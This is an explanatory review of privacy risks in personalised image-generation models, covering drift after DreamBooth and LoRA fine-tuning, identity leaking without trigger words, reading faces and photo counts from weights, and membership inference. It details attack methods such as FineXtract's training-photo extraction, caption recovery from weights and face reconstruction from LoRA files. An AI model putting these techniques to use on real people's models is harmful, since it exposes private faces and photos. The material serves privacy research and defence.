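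The losses for single classes look far worse. After fine-tuning, the models mistook vacuum cleaners for microwaves, drills or laptops. The 64-point drop on the Flowers set is uncertain because that set has only five test photos per class, and the worst of 102 classes will look bad partly by chance. The 32-point drop on CIFAR10 is more reliable because that set has 50 photos per class.

*DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a different classifier, which has the model draw 240 pictures of each class and matches real photos to the closest set. Across three versions of Stable Diffusion, the average change after DreamBooth was close to zero, but the results varied widely. On Flowers, the models based on version 1.5 lost 2.88 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.21 between models, so some of the ten must have improved while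 others got much worse. The average loss therefore depends on how it is measured, but both studies found that fine-tuning on one subject can badly damage a few unrelated concepts.

The researchers also built a tool that searches for the words a fine-tuned model handles most differently from its base model. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on a dog, these words included "dog", "woman" and "car". For version 3.5, they included "bible", "dragon" and "devil".

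### Stronger drift near the trained subject

In the 2024 study, Laria and colleagues also tested ten synonyms for each subject, such as "pooch" and "mutt" for the dog. The similarity between the base model's pictures and the fine-tuned model's fell further than it had for the 10,000 general prompts. The example pictures from the dog model show far fewer breeds and viewpoints than the base model's.

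For the two people, the synonyms were words like "guy", "bloke" and "gentleman". All ten synonyms refer to men, so the study can't show what happened to prompts about women. All ten models had trained with class images, so the loss meant to protect the class did not fully protect words close to it.

### Drift correction

The fix that Laria and colleagues propose, called *drift correction*, keeps the class images and changes what the network has to match on them:

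$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert \;+\; \lambda\, w_{t'}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x^{pr}_{t'}, c^{pr}, t') - \epsilon_\theta(x^{pr}_{t'}, c^{pr}, t')\rVert\,\right]$$

The part before the plus sign is unchanged, and $\theta^*$ denotes the frozen base model. Prior preservation trains the network to estimate the noise added to the class image, while drift correction trains it to match the base model's estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

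Suppose the true noise at one point of a class image is 1.0 and the base model's estimate is 0.8. Prior preservation pulls the network towards 1.0, whereas drift correction holds it at 0.8. With unlimited class images, the pulls towards the true noise would roughly cancel out, because a well-trained model's estimate is already the best average guess. With only 200 images, repeated throughout training, they don't cancel, and the model starts to fit those particular images. *Noise Consistency Regularization for Improved Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (2025) also criticises prior preservation for skewing the model towards the class images.

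The change recovered most of the lost accuracy. With both losses, the models scored 80.98% on CIFAR10 and 69.07% on Food, and the worst drop on Flowers shrank from 64 points to 42. Likeness to the subject hardly changed (0.428 on the DINO score, compared with 0.424), and fit to the prompt slipped from 0.790 to 0.780. In a user study, 24 participants looked at a base model's picture and chose which of two fine-tuned models had produced the closer picture. They picked the drift-corrected version 66% of the time.

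Drift correction still uses only images of the subject's class. *Preserve and Personalize* shows the limits of this in a small experiment, in which a diffusion model learned five groups of points on a plane and was then trained on a sixth. Prior preservation partly kept the one group chosen as the class, but the other four drifted. The paper's alternative adds a penalty for moving any weight away from its original value. This restrains the whole model, needs no class images and cuts training time by more than half.

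### A changed picture is not the same as a leaked face

These tests show that fine-tuning changes the pictures a model draws for prompts without the trigger word. The pictures can change a lot without the person in the training photos appearing in them, so the tests don't prove identity leakage.

Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 19 prompts and measured the distance between the base model's set and each fine-tuned model's set. For "face", the average distance was 2.00, compared with 1.41 over all the prompts and almost zero for two sets from the base model. Eight of the ten models had trained on things such as a lamp or a waterfall, so most of that change can't come from a trained person's face appearing in the images. The training photos may have contributed in other ways, since a separate test found that their background colour affected the colours of unrelated pictures.

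The CLIP similarity score could also be high despite a leak. If a model draws the trained person where the base model would have drawn a stranger of the same age and sex, the score might barely drop, even though this kind of leak matters most for privacy.

A direct test would fine-tune a model on a person, prompt it for "a person", and use face recognition to compare the results with the subject's photos. It would also run the same comparison on the base model. Ruiz and colleagues did part of this by scoring generic class images, but only for pets and objects and without the base model comparison in their main results.

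### Leaving out the trigger word

Koh, Moon and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Let Triggers Control*. They trained LoRA models of four public figures, including Keanu Reeves and the YouTuber MrBeast, and of two cartoon characters. They used 50 images of each and several base models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image. When they left the trigger word out of the prompt, the likeness scores of the ordinary LoRA models stayed about the same, and some rose.

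They blame the captions. Many people who train LoRA models describe each photo in detail, so the trigger word keeps appearing next to words such as "male" or "red hat". Nothing in the training indicates which word should be linked to the person's identity, so the model links it to all of them. The toy model in the previous section behaved the same way when trained on the trigger prompt alone.

As a remedy, Koh and colleagues randomly delete words from the captions during training. They delete a word more often if it frequently appears with the trigger, and they never delete the trigger. With this change, scores fell sharply when the trigger was left out of the prompt, which supports their explanation.

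This is good evidence that ordinary LoRA training can make a real person's likeness appear without the trigger word in the prompt. However, the experiment was not designed to test the prior preservation loss, and training on 50 photos with detailed captions is very different from training on five photos with one short caption. The published scores also contain what looks like a copying error. For four of the six subjects, the full method's results on FLUX and on Qwen-Image are almost identical, down to the fourth decimal place on the DINO score. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its exact size.

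Another study makes the relevant measurement on a current model but reports it only for prompts with the trigger word. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) used AI to invent six people, so the base model could not already know them. They made ten images of each person and trained a separate DreamBooth LoRA on FLUX.1 for each. They then tried to imitate each LoRA with a much simpler change, adding a fixed set of numbers inside the network that was the same for every prompt and token.

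On face recognition, the fixed change recovered 68% to 83% of the likeness that the LoRA had added. A change that does not depend on the prompt can therefore give a model much of a person's look, although its effect on the picture can still vary with the prompt. In the example images, the face has the person's general look but is recognisably someone else's. Meral and colleagues did leave out the trigger word for four other models, of subjects such as a cat toy. Their brief comparison implies that the DreamBooth models kept some likeness without it, but they give no figures.

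Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran a smaller experiment on a face model with no trigger word. Fraser trained a LoRA on 52 generated pictures chosen for their resemblance to Marilyn Monroe, without using her name. The prompt "portrait of a woman, studio photography" was then enough to produce similar faces. Fraser used face recognition only to compare the generated faces with one another, so their resemblance to Monroe is Fraser's judgment.

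### Why the identity reaches other prompts

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TARA*, measured how strongly DreamBooth LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL change the keys and values of every token in the prompt. The LoRAs acted mainly on a marker that the software places at the start of every prompt, rather than on the trigger word.

The text encoder in these models lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Nothing comes before the opening marker, so its vector is identical in every prompt, with or without the trigger word. A LoRA that acts mainly on this marker therefore makes much of its change to the cross-attention layers whatever the user types.

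Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, give a formula that explains why a LoRA has no on-off switch. If $\Delta W$ is the LoRA's change to a weight matrix and $z$ is the vector going into that layer, the size of the LoRA's effect is given by

$$\lVert \Delta W z \rVert^2 = \sum_{j} \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{\top} z)^2$$

The $v_j$ are the few directions the LoRA has learned to respond to, and $\sigma_j$ is the strength of its response to $v_j$. Only a vector at right angles to all of these directions has no effect. The LoRA responds to any other vector in proportion to the vector's overlap with them, whether it comes from the trigger word, the class noun or an unrelated word.

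Qiu and colleagues use this to help platforms check files whose uploaders hide their contents. Their software uses only the weights to search for prompts that overlap strongly with the learned directions, then generates images from the best candidates. For LoRAs of real people, these images had an average distance of 0.078 from reference images, where 0.3 or less counts as a match. The method also worked on files with meaningless trigger words, at distances of 0.129 to 0.252. They measured distance with CLIP, not face recognition, so the scores are better evidence of a general match than of an exact likeness. Searching for an identity deliberately is also different from producing it by accident, but the results show that an undisclosed trigger word does not keep the identity hidden.

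### What makes leakage likelier

Leaving out the class images has the clearest effect. In a test by Laria and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from the base model's 81.60% to 63.24% without class images. It was 76.10% with 50 class images and only 77.12% with 2,000. The quality of the images matters too. In *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025), a model trained with portraits from Flickr in place of its own class images could no longer draw "a man" or "a woman" properly after a few steps.

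There is less evidence on long training, and stopping early isn't a reliable defence. *T-LoRA* (2025) includes a LoRA trained on photos of a cat. After only 200 steps, the LoRA was already copying a flower from the photos and still getting the cat wrong.

Users can also multiply $\Delta W$ by a number they choose when they generate pictures. At a strength of 1.5, the LoRA's effect on each layer grows by half, both for the trigger word and for everything else. Raising the strength to improve a weak likeness therefore also increases any leak into prompts without the trigger.

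Combining several LoRAs adds another risk. Peng and colleagues found that the files interfere with one another because they all act on the same opening marker. Some subjects lost their identity, and features of one appeared on another. If someone loads the files of two people and types only one trigger word, both sets of changes are still in the network. People may be an especially hard case because they share a class noun. *TokenStream* (2026), which covers video and non-human subjects, reports that two subjects with the same class noun did not appear as distinct identities. Giving each a distinguishing description in the prompt lowered the likeness score further, from 0.515 to 0.431.

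### How far the trigger word holds

In ordinary use, "only when the trigger appears" is roughly right for a single model with its own class images and moderate settings, because the trigger word produces a much closer likeness than the class noun does. But the model does not otherwise behave as it did before fine-tuning. Laria and colleagues found drift in every family of models they tested. Whether, and how often, the prompt "a person" produces a private person's face remains largely unmeasured for DreamBooth with prior preservation. For LoRAs trained on detailed captions, Koh and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen easily.

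A learned subject can be strictly limited to prompts that contain its trigger word, but this takes a different design from ordinary DreamBooth and LoRA files, which don't check for the trigger. Peng and colleagues add a mask that cancels the LoRA's effect on the keys and values of every token except the trigger word. *V-Engram* (2026) goes further and stores each subject in a separate memory that is used only when the prompt contains an exact match for a registered trigger. On 56 prompts without a registered trigger, the memory added nothing, so the model was identical to the base model.

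## 65,000 models of faces: what the weights alone reveal

The tests so far evaluate a personalised model by the images it generates, but anyone who has the file can also study its weights directly, without typing a prompt. A single LoRA file is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance what any of its weights does. With a large collection of LoRAs of known subjects, researchers can compare the files and find which combinations of weights go with which faces.

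In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues trained about 65,000 models, each on one person's face. They call their method weights2weights.

### Building the collection

The 65,000 face models were built from CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "bald". An image generator made ten new pictures of the person in each photo, and DreamBooth trained a small LoRA on those ten. The base model was always Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned for photorealistic portraits.

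Dravid and colleagues trained each model on ten pictures generated from one real photo of a celebrity, because a celebrity can look very different from one photo to the next, while pictures made from the same photo resemble each other. They therefore counted two photos of the same celebrity as two identities. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published files and found that the 64,974 models cover only 9,256 distinct people, with a median of six models each.

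Each LoRA has rank 1 and contains 99,648 numbers. The total Dravid and colleagues give is right only if it includes the self-attention layers, which pass information between regions of the picture. They describe the modified layers as cross-attention layers, but Grävinghoff and colleagues list both kinds.

Each model's 99,648 numbers define a point in a space with that many dimensions. Dravid and colleagues suspected that models of faces occupy only a small part of this space. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in the space by how much the models vary along them. Keeping the top 1,000 directions reduces each model to 1,000 coordinates. Moving along the top direction seems to change age, hair colour and hairstyle together, and the other directions don't match single facial features either.

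### Finding the direction for a beard

To find a direction that does match a feature, Dravid and colleagues combined the coordinates with the CelebA labels. For a beard, they fitted one weight to each of the 1,000 coordinates, so that the weighted sum comes out high for models of bearded people and low for the rest. This is a linear classifier, fitted by ordinary least squares. Converted back to the full set of 99,648 numbers, its weights form a direction $\mathbf{n}$, and an edit moves a model $\theta$ some distance $\alpha$ along it:

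$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha\,\mathbf{n}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that each model has two coordinates instead of 1,000, the beard direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a positive dot product with that direction means a beard. A model at $(1, -2)$ has a dot product of $0.6 - 1.6 = -1.0$, so the person is clean-shaven. Moving the model three units along the beard direction puts it at $(2.8, 0.4)$, where the dot product is $2.0$, so the person has a beard. The move changes nothing at right angles to the beard direction, so the rest of the face should stay much the same.

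The edit changes the model itself, so the beard appears in every picture the model generates of that person, whatever the pose or setting. The same kind of edit could change a person's apparent age or weight.

The direction for a beard partly overlaps with the direction for "male", because most bearded people in the collection are men. The overlap shrank as Dravid and colleagues added more models. With only 100 coordinates, the direction for a goatee relied partly on skin colour, and with 10,000, it could also change eye colour or clothes.

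Dravid and colleagues compared the edits with adding the attribute to the prompt, as in "chubby [V] person", and with Concept Sliders, which trains a separate LoRA to strengthen or weaken an attribute. They used a face-recognition network to score how closely the edited face still matched the original.

| Edit | Prompt | Concept Sliders | weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
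| Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

In a study with 25 people, participants preferred the weights2weights edit to the Concept Sliders edit 71.6% of the time and to the prompt-based edit 87.2% of the time.

### Inventing a person, or copying one from a photo

The same coordinates can produce a model of someone who doesn't exist. For each coordinate, the program draws a random value from a bell curve with the average and spread found in the collection. Together, the values make a new LoRA that draws one consistent, realistic face. Dravid and colleagues compared several of these faces with their nearest neighbours in the collection, who are real celebrities. The invented faces were not copies, but they shared features with the neighbours, such as a jawline, an eye shape or facial hair.

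The method can also use a single photo to make a model of a real person who isn't in the collection. Training uses the ordinary diffusion loss on that photo, but it adjusts only 10,000 coordinates instead of all 99,648 numbers. The new model is therefore a combination of patterns from the existing face models, which makes it harder for it to memorise the photo. With 1,000 coordinates, the face wasn't consistent from one picture to the next. With 20,000, the model overfitted to the photo and drew distorted close-ups of the face whatever the prompt.

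Dravid and colleagues tested this on 100 portraits from FFHQ, a set of faces collected from Flickr, again using face recognition to score likeness.

| Method | Training pictures | Likeness | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth LoRA | One photo | 0.43 | 200 seconds |
| Celeb-Basis | One photo | 0.60 | – |
| IP-Adapter FaceID | One photo | 0.62 | – |
| weights2weights | One photo | 0.64 | 55 seconds |
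| DreamBooth LoRA | Several pictures generated from the photo | 0.69 | 220 seconds |

Celeb-Basis learns a face by adjusting text embeddings, and IP-Adapter FaceID feeds a face photo to the generator through a small added network. Both score close to weights2weights, but 20 participants in a second study preferred weights2weights to Celeb-Basis 86.6% of the time and to IP-Adapter FaceID 77.2% of the time. Dravid and colleagues treat the last row as a rough upper limit, but that method also starts from one photo and uses a generator to make more. Either way, one photo is enough for a recognisable model. The 55 seconds exclude the time spent training the 65,000 models, but others don't have to repeat that training because the collection is public.

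The method does worse on people whose features are rare in the collection, for whom it produces the closest face it can build.

### Reading a face from a file

The sum that sets how far the program moves a model along the beard direction also indicates whether the person already has a beard, so a person's features can be found in the file without generating a picture. Dravid and colleagues used the directions only for editing and did not measure how often they correctly identify features in a new file.

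Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained 10,177 LoRAs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one for each person in CelebA, using 21 real photos per person. From the weights alone, their program predicted CelebA's 40 attributes for people it had not seen, with an average AUROC of 0.896. AUROC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen LoRA of someone with an attribute above one of someone without it, and random guessing scores 0.5.

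The program was right about "male" 98.04% of the time and about "big lips" 76.47% of the time. Three existing programs that look at the photos reached at most 73.13% on "big lips", so some of the errors probably occur because the label is vague. Han and colleagues publish accuracy for only nine attributes, picked from those where their method compares best with the photo-based programs. All nine figures correspond to whole numbers out of 306 files, although the stated test share, a tenth of the collection, would be about 1,000.

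Accuracy also makes results for rare attributes look better than they are. Only 2.5% of the faces in the weights2weights collection are bald, so a program that always answered "not bald" would be right 97.5% of the time. The F1 score avoids this by combining the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found. Han and colleagues' program had an F1 score of 75.02 out of 100 with all the answers pooled, but only 50.38 when each attribute counted equally, so it reads common attributes much better than rare ones.

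Simpler programs that read the raw numbers did far worse, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.61. A LoRA stores its change as a product $BA$, and doubling every number in $B$ while halving every number in $A$ gives the same product and therefore the same pictures. At rank 8, there are many more ways to rewrite the two matrices without changing the product. Han and colleagues first convert every file to a standard form that depends only on the product, and without this step their program lost most of its advantage. A rank-1 file allows only the rescaling, which probably helps explain why Dravid and colleagues could work with the raw numbers.

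Grävinghoff and colleagues tested directions on the weights2weights files and found a similar pattern. "Male" and "eyeglasses" were the easiest to read from the weights, and "oval face" was much harder. Their scores are probably too high, because different models of the same celebrity could appear in both the training and test files. Han and colleagues avoid this problem because they have only one file per person. In both studies, the program predicts labels that annotators gave to faces, and for several attributes those labels are a matter of opinion.

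### When the trigger word is unknown

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, want platforms to be able to detect LoRAs made to produce child sexual abuse material from their weights, without generating any images. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, they trained 300 LoRAs on ordinary synthetic faces as a lawful substitute and used a classifier to tell adults, youths and children apart, with an AUROC of 0.993.

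Their classifier uses a different side of the LoRA from the one described in the previous section. Qiu and colleagues look at the input directions that a LoRA responds to. Africa and colleagues look at the main direction that the LoRA adds to a layer's output. In a simplified form, the change is

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^{\top}$$

where $a$ is the cue in the prompt, $w$ is what the LoRA adds when the cue is present, and $\gamma$ is the strength. A new trigger word changes $a$, but $w$ still has to produce the same subject.

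Africa and colleagues trained 60 LoRAs to associate a person's age only with the phrase "sks person", using class images as in DreamBooth. The AUROC fell to 0.83. They compare this with a chance level of 0.33, but random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the margin is smaller than they suggest. The AUROC was 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. The trigger word and class images hid some of the information, but most of it was still readable.

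Adding random noise to the file did little to hide the subject. With noise at twice the scale of the weights, the AUROC for age was still 0.971. In Grävinghoff and colleagues' test, noise at three quarters of the weights' typical spread turned most faces into meaningless texture. The two studies used LoRAs of different ranks and may not measure noise the same way, but they suggest that an uploader who added noise would ruin the model before hiding its subject.

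Qiu and colleagues trained pairs of LoRAs on the same photos, one with a readable name as the trigger and the other with a meaningless string. For real people on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance between the images their method found and the reference images rose from 0.078 with the name to 0.224 with the string, still under their cutoff of 0.3. Their method relies mostly on searching the weights, then generates a few pictures to check its candidates. The distance for real people was 0.472 without the weight-based search and 0.096 without the picture check.

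Qiu and colleagues also trained LoRAs designed to evade the search by spreading their response across many directions. Among those that could still draw their subject, 4.0% escaped detection. But the researchers warn that finding nothing in a file doesn't show it is harmless.

Weights can also reveal traits that don't show up in generated images. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a "weight lens", which scores each word by how strongly a LoRA's changes point in that word's direction. The lens was applied to LoRAs for a diffusion model's text encoder that had acquired a preference for a colour. It ranked the right colour first out of 12,688 words in 14 of 15 cases, although the colours did not appear in the images.

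For language models, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a model's outputs reveal the subject of its training data better than simple statistics of its weights do.

### Limits of the evidence

Dravid and colleagues' experiments on people cover only synthetic pictures, one base model and rank-1 LoRAs. Later studies relax each of these limits, but not all at once. Han and colleagues used real photos and rank-8 LoRAs. Their program, trained on files for Stable Diffusion 1.4, worked almost as well on files for version 1.5 as a program trained on 1.5 itself (AUROC 0.892 compared with 0.893), but the two versions are closely related. Africa and colleagues covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX at ranks of 8 to 32, but had to train a separate detector for each base model.

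All the methods for reading attributes must be trained on a collection of labelled LoRAs. They also take single, unmerged files as input, whereas users often combine several LoRAs or merge one into its base model. None of these studies identifies a named private person from the weights alone. Knowing that someone is male, wears glasses and has grey hair rules out many people but still leaves a very large number.

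### Counting the photos

The weights also contain information about the number of training photos. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, noticed that LoRAs trained on fewer images have larger weight changes. They think this is because a model overfits faster when it trains repeatedly on the same few images.

The method estimates how many images a LoRA was trained on. It takes the singular values of each matrix in the file, which measure the strength of the change in each of the matrix's main directions. For each matrix, it finds the one with the most similar singular values among LoRAs trained on a known number of images. Each match counts as a vote for that number, and the method picks the number with the most votes.

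| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 16.7% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 16.7% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 20% |

The top row covers the range in which DreamBooth normally works, where the method's average error was only 0.36 images. The other rows have higher scores partly because their options are further apart. The training images showed many kinds of subject, and the method did not need to know the subject in advance.

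In practice, the number of training images may be harder to recover. Salama and colleagues used the same learning rate for all their models, but a higher rate or longer training can also make the weight changes larger. Someone inspecting an unknown file may not know either setting. Random seeds and a different batch size each lowered accuracy by about four or five percentage points in the range up to 50 images.

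The count matters for privacy because someone trying to reconstruct the training photos can use it to tell when they have found them all. Salama and colleagues also tested a simple defence, adding mirror-image copies of the photos during training. For models trained on up to 50 images, this lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 59.7%, still more than three times the rate for guessing.

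## Recovering training photos from shared models

The weights of a personalised model can reveal a person's rough appearance and the number of photos used. A recovered photo would reveal much more, because it also shows the person's surroundings. Ruiz and colleagues noticed that DreamBooth models sometimes produce near copies of their training photos by accident. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents FineXtract, a method that tries to produce such copies on purpose.

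FineXtract needs the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. This is realistic, because people who share a model usually name its base model so that others can use it. By default, Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training caption. The attacker knows nothing about the photos.

### Extrapolating from the base model

The method rests on an assumption about what fine-tuning does. A few hundred or a thousand training steps move the model only part of the way from its old behaviour towards reproducing the new photos. Wu and colleagues write this as

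$$p_{\theta'}(x) \propto p_\theta(x)^{1-\lambda}\, q(x)^{\lambda}$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the likelihood that the base model draws a picture $x$, $p_{\theta'}(x)$ is the likelihood for the fine-tuned model, and $q(x)$ is the likelihood for a perfect generator of the training photos. The number $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model draws only the photos) and grows with the number of training steps.

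Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average. A diffusion model's noise estimate corresponds to the slope of this logarithm, so the fine-tuned model's estimate should lie between the base model's estimate and the one a perfect generator of the photos would make. The attacker has the first two and can solve for the third:

$$\epsilon_q = \epsilon_{\theta'} + (w-1)(\epsilon_{\theta'} - \epsilon_\theta), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

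Suppose the base model estimates 0.2 for one value in the picture and the fine-tuned model estimates 0.3. If fine-tuning moved the estimate a third of the way towards the one that points to the training photos, then $w = 3$ and that estimate is $0.3 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. FineXtract makes this correction for every value at every denoising step, which steers the picture towards the photos.

When the attacker knows the caption, the formula closely resembles classifier-free guidance. Ordinary guidance takes both the captioned and uncaptioned estimates from the same model, whereas FineXtract takes the captioned estimate from the fine-tuned model and the uncaptioned one from the base model. The difference between the two estimates therefore includes everything the model learned from the photos as well as the effect of the caption.

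The assumption is only approximately true, and the file does not include $\lambda$, so Wu and colleagues found good guidance strengths by trial. These were 3 for DreamBooth and 5 for LoRA. Lower values steer the output less strongly towards the training photos, and higher values often produce unrealistic pictures. Their formula also contains a small correction term, which worked best when slightly negative, although the derivation implies it should not be negative.

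### Finding the copies among the outputs

Each picture still starts from random noise, so the outputs vary. FineXtract generates 50 pictures for every training photo, or 250 for a model trained on five photos. Wu and colleagues measured 3.4 seconds per picture on an Nvidia A100 chip, so generating 250 takes about 14 minutes.

The program then looks for near-identical pictures that appear repeatedly, since these are the most likely to be copies of training photos. It compares every pair using SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, and links two pictures if their similarity passes a threshold. It then finds groups in which every picture is linked to every other, raising the threshold until the number of groups equals the number of training photos. From each group, it returns the picture most similar to the rest.

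Wu and colleagues score the result by comparing the returned pictures with the real photos, again using SSCD. They count a photo as recovered if its similarity to a returned picture is above 0.7, and they also report a looser count with a threshold of 0.6.

### How many photos came back

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four to six photos of each of the 30 subjects from the original DreamBooth experiments, and on ten paintings by each of 20 artists. They also attacked ten models that other people had posted on Hugging Face along with the training pictures. For comparison, they ran ordinary classifier-free guidance on the same models, followed by the same grouping step.

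| Models attacked | Ordinary guidance, above 0.7 | Ordinary guidance, above 0.6 | FineXtract, above 0.7 | FineXtract, above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and pets, DreamBooth | 15% | 36% | 25% | 45% |
| Objects and pets, LoRA | 1% | 5% | 4% | 18% |
| Artists, DreamBooth | 3% | 11% | 6% | 22% |
| Artists, LoRA | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Hugging Face, DreamBooth | 4% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Hugging Face, LoRA | 0% | 4% | 2% | 11% |

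For a DreamBooth model trained on five photos, a 25% recovery rate is one or two photos at the strict threshold. Ordinary guidance recovered 15%, so someone who knows the caption can get some copies just by generating many pictures and keeping the ones that recur.

LoRA models yielded far fewer training photos, but the loose rate for objects and pets was still 18%.

FineXtract returns as many pictures as there were training photos, so when it recovers 25% of the photos, roughly three in four of the returned pictures are not close copies. Without the originals, the attacker cannot easily tell which ones are.

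### How far the results apply to faces

None of the experiments was designed to test photos of real people. Wu and colleagues name six of the ten Hugging Face models, including models of a cat, Mr Potato Head, a yarn art style and the video game character Ciri. The DreamBooth subjects are objects and pets. Faces could be easier to extract, because the base model already draws them well, or harder, because small errors matter more in a face.

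Wu and colleagues also departed from the published DreamBooth method by training without the prior preservation loss and using captions such as "a dog", with no trigger word. The loss reduces copying, so fewer photos may be recoverable from a model trained with it. The models from Hugging Face are better evidence because other people trained them for their own purposes, but there were only ten.

FineXtract also needs the number of training photos, which Wu and colleagues supplied. An attacker could estimate this number from the weights using Salama and colleagues' method. Extraction gets harder as the number of photos grows, so people who train on a handful of pictures, as DreamBooth recommends, are most at risk.

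Extraction also worked less well on some base models. With four of the artists, the loose recovery rate was 35% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 25% for SDXL and 5% for AltDiffusion, a multilingual model.

### Recovering the caption from the weights

Keeping the caption, including the trigger word, secret may not protect the training photos, because the shared model's weights contain traces of the caption. In the test on four artists, however, FineXtract recovered no photos with an empty caption, even at the loose threshold.

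The first layer that fine-tuning changes is often a matrix that multiplies the caption's vectors. If the caption is one word with vector $e_0$, each basic training step changes the matrix by some column of numbers times $e_0$, so the total change responds most strongly to $e_0$. An attacker can subtract the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one and search for the words that produce the largest response. Real captions have several words, and the usual training software does not update the matrix in exactly this way, so Wu and colleagues combine about 20 such layers and search for a short caption that fits them all.

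The search recovered the caption "art style of Post Impressionism vincent" as "attributed impressionism vincent" in no more than two minutes on one A100. With three-word captions recovered this way, FineXtract's loose rate was 15%, compared with 35% with the full caption.

The evidence comes from only four artists, all famous painters whose names the base model had already learned. Wu and colleagues did not try to recover a meaningless string such as "sks" in this test, so it shows that a caption can leak but is weaker evidence that a random trigger word can. Long captions were also harder to recover, and for one about Leonardo da Vinci the search returned words such as "marriott" and "tuesdaythoughts".

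### Rebuilding a face without the trigger word

An attacker who only wants to know what the person looks like may not need the caption. Yao (2024), in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, trained a network that takes a LoRA file as input and produces a substitute for the encoded prompt. The attacker feeds this substitute to the personalised model, which draws the person.

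To train the network, Yao repeatedly fine-tuned a LoRA on photos of one person and adjusted the network so that its output helped that LoRA remove noise from the photos. Waiting for each LoRA to finish training would have been slow, so Yao updated the network after every fine-tuning step and gave it the number of steps the LoRA had completed. The training data covered 5,000 people from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. The tests used people from the same set who were not in the training data.

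These tests used ordinary DreamBooth LoRAs, trained with 200 class images and random strings of 4 to 11 letters as trigger words. A face-recognition network identified the right person in 99% of the reconstructed pictures, the same rate as for pictures made with the real trigger word. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the rates were 97% and 98%, respectively. Two older attacks, which try to find an input that would have produced the same weight changes, reached about 1%.

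When Yao trained the network to reproduce the encoded prompt itself, recognition fell to 23%. Yao concludes that many different inputs can make a personalised model draw its subject, so an attacker does not have to find the original one. Consistent with this, Koh and colleagues found that LoRA models often draw their subject without the trigger.

These pictures show the right person but are not copies of the training photos. Yao argues that they should still count as a privacy leak, because a new picture with a recognisable face identifies the person as well as a training photo would. But the new picture does not reveal what else was in the original photos.

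The 99% figure may also be higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. The network was trained on LoRAs made with the same settings as the ones it attacked, and moving to Stable Diffusion 2.1 required a new network. The people were celebrities, some of whom the base model could probably draw already. Yao does not report results for the prompt "a person", so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the network rather than identity leakage.

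### Testing whether a particular photo was used

*Membership inference* estimates whether a given picture was in a model's training set. A person who finds a model of themselves online can use it to judge whether a certain photo went into the model, and an attacker can use it to judge which of a set of possible copies are real training photos.

One way to test whether a model was trained on a picture is to add noise to the picture and measure the model's error in removing it. Training reduces this error for the training pictures, but a good model also removes noise well from pictures it has never seen. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, found that this test was barely better than guessing on a model fine-tuned on Flickr photos, with an AUROC of 0.524.

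Their own method, LoFIT, looks at how the error would change with a different caption. Let $r$ be the model's error with the original caption, and let $\delta$ be the shift in its estimate when it receives another caption. The score is

$$v = \frac{\langle r, \delta\rangle}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

A negative $v$ means that a small move towards the other caption's estimate would reduce the error. In an invented example with two picture values, the error is $(0.3, 0.1)$ and the shift is $(-0.4, 0)$. Then $v = -0.3$, so another caption could reduce the error a lot, and the picture was probably not in the training set. If the error is $(0.05, 0.1)$ with the same shift, then $v = -0.05$. Training has already fitted the model to that picture and its caption, so another caption can improve the estimate less. LoFIT averages this score over many captions, noise levels and noise draws.

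On Stable Diffusion 1.4 models fine-tuned on three sets of pictures, LoFIT identified training pictures with AUROCs of 0.935, 0.954 and 0.896. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused pictures, it caught between 27% and 48% of the training pictures. On the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has an enormous training set, the AUROC was only 0.602. Pictures recently used for fine-tuning are therefore much easier to detect than those used to train a base model.

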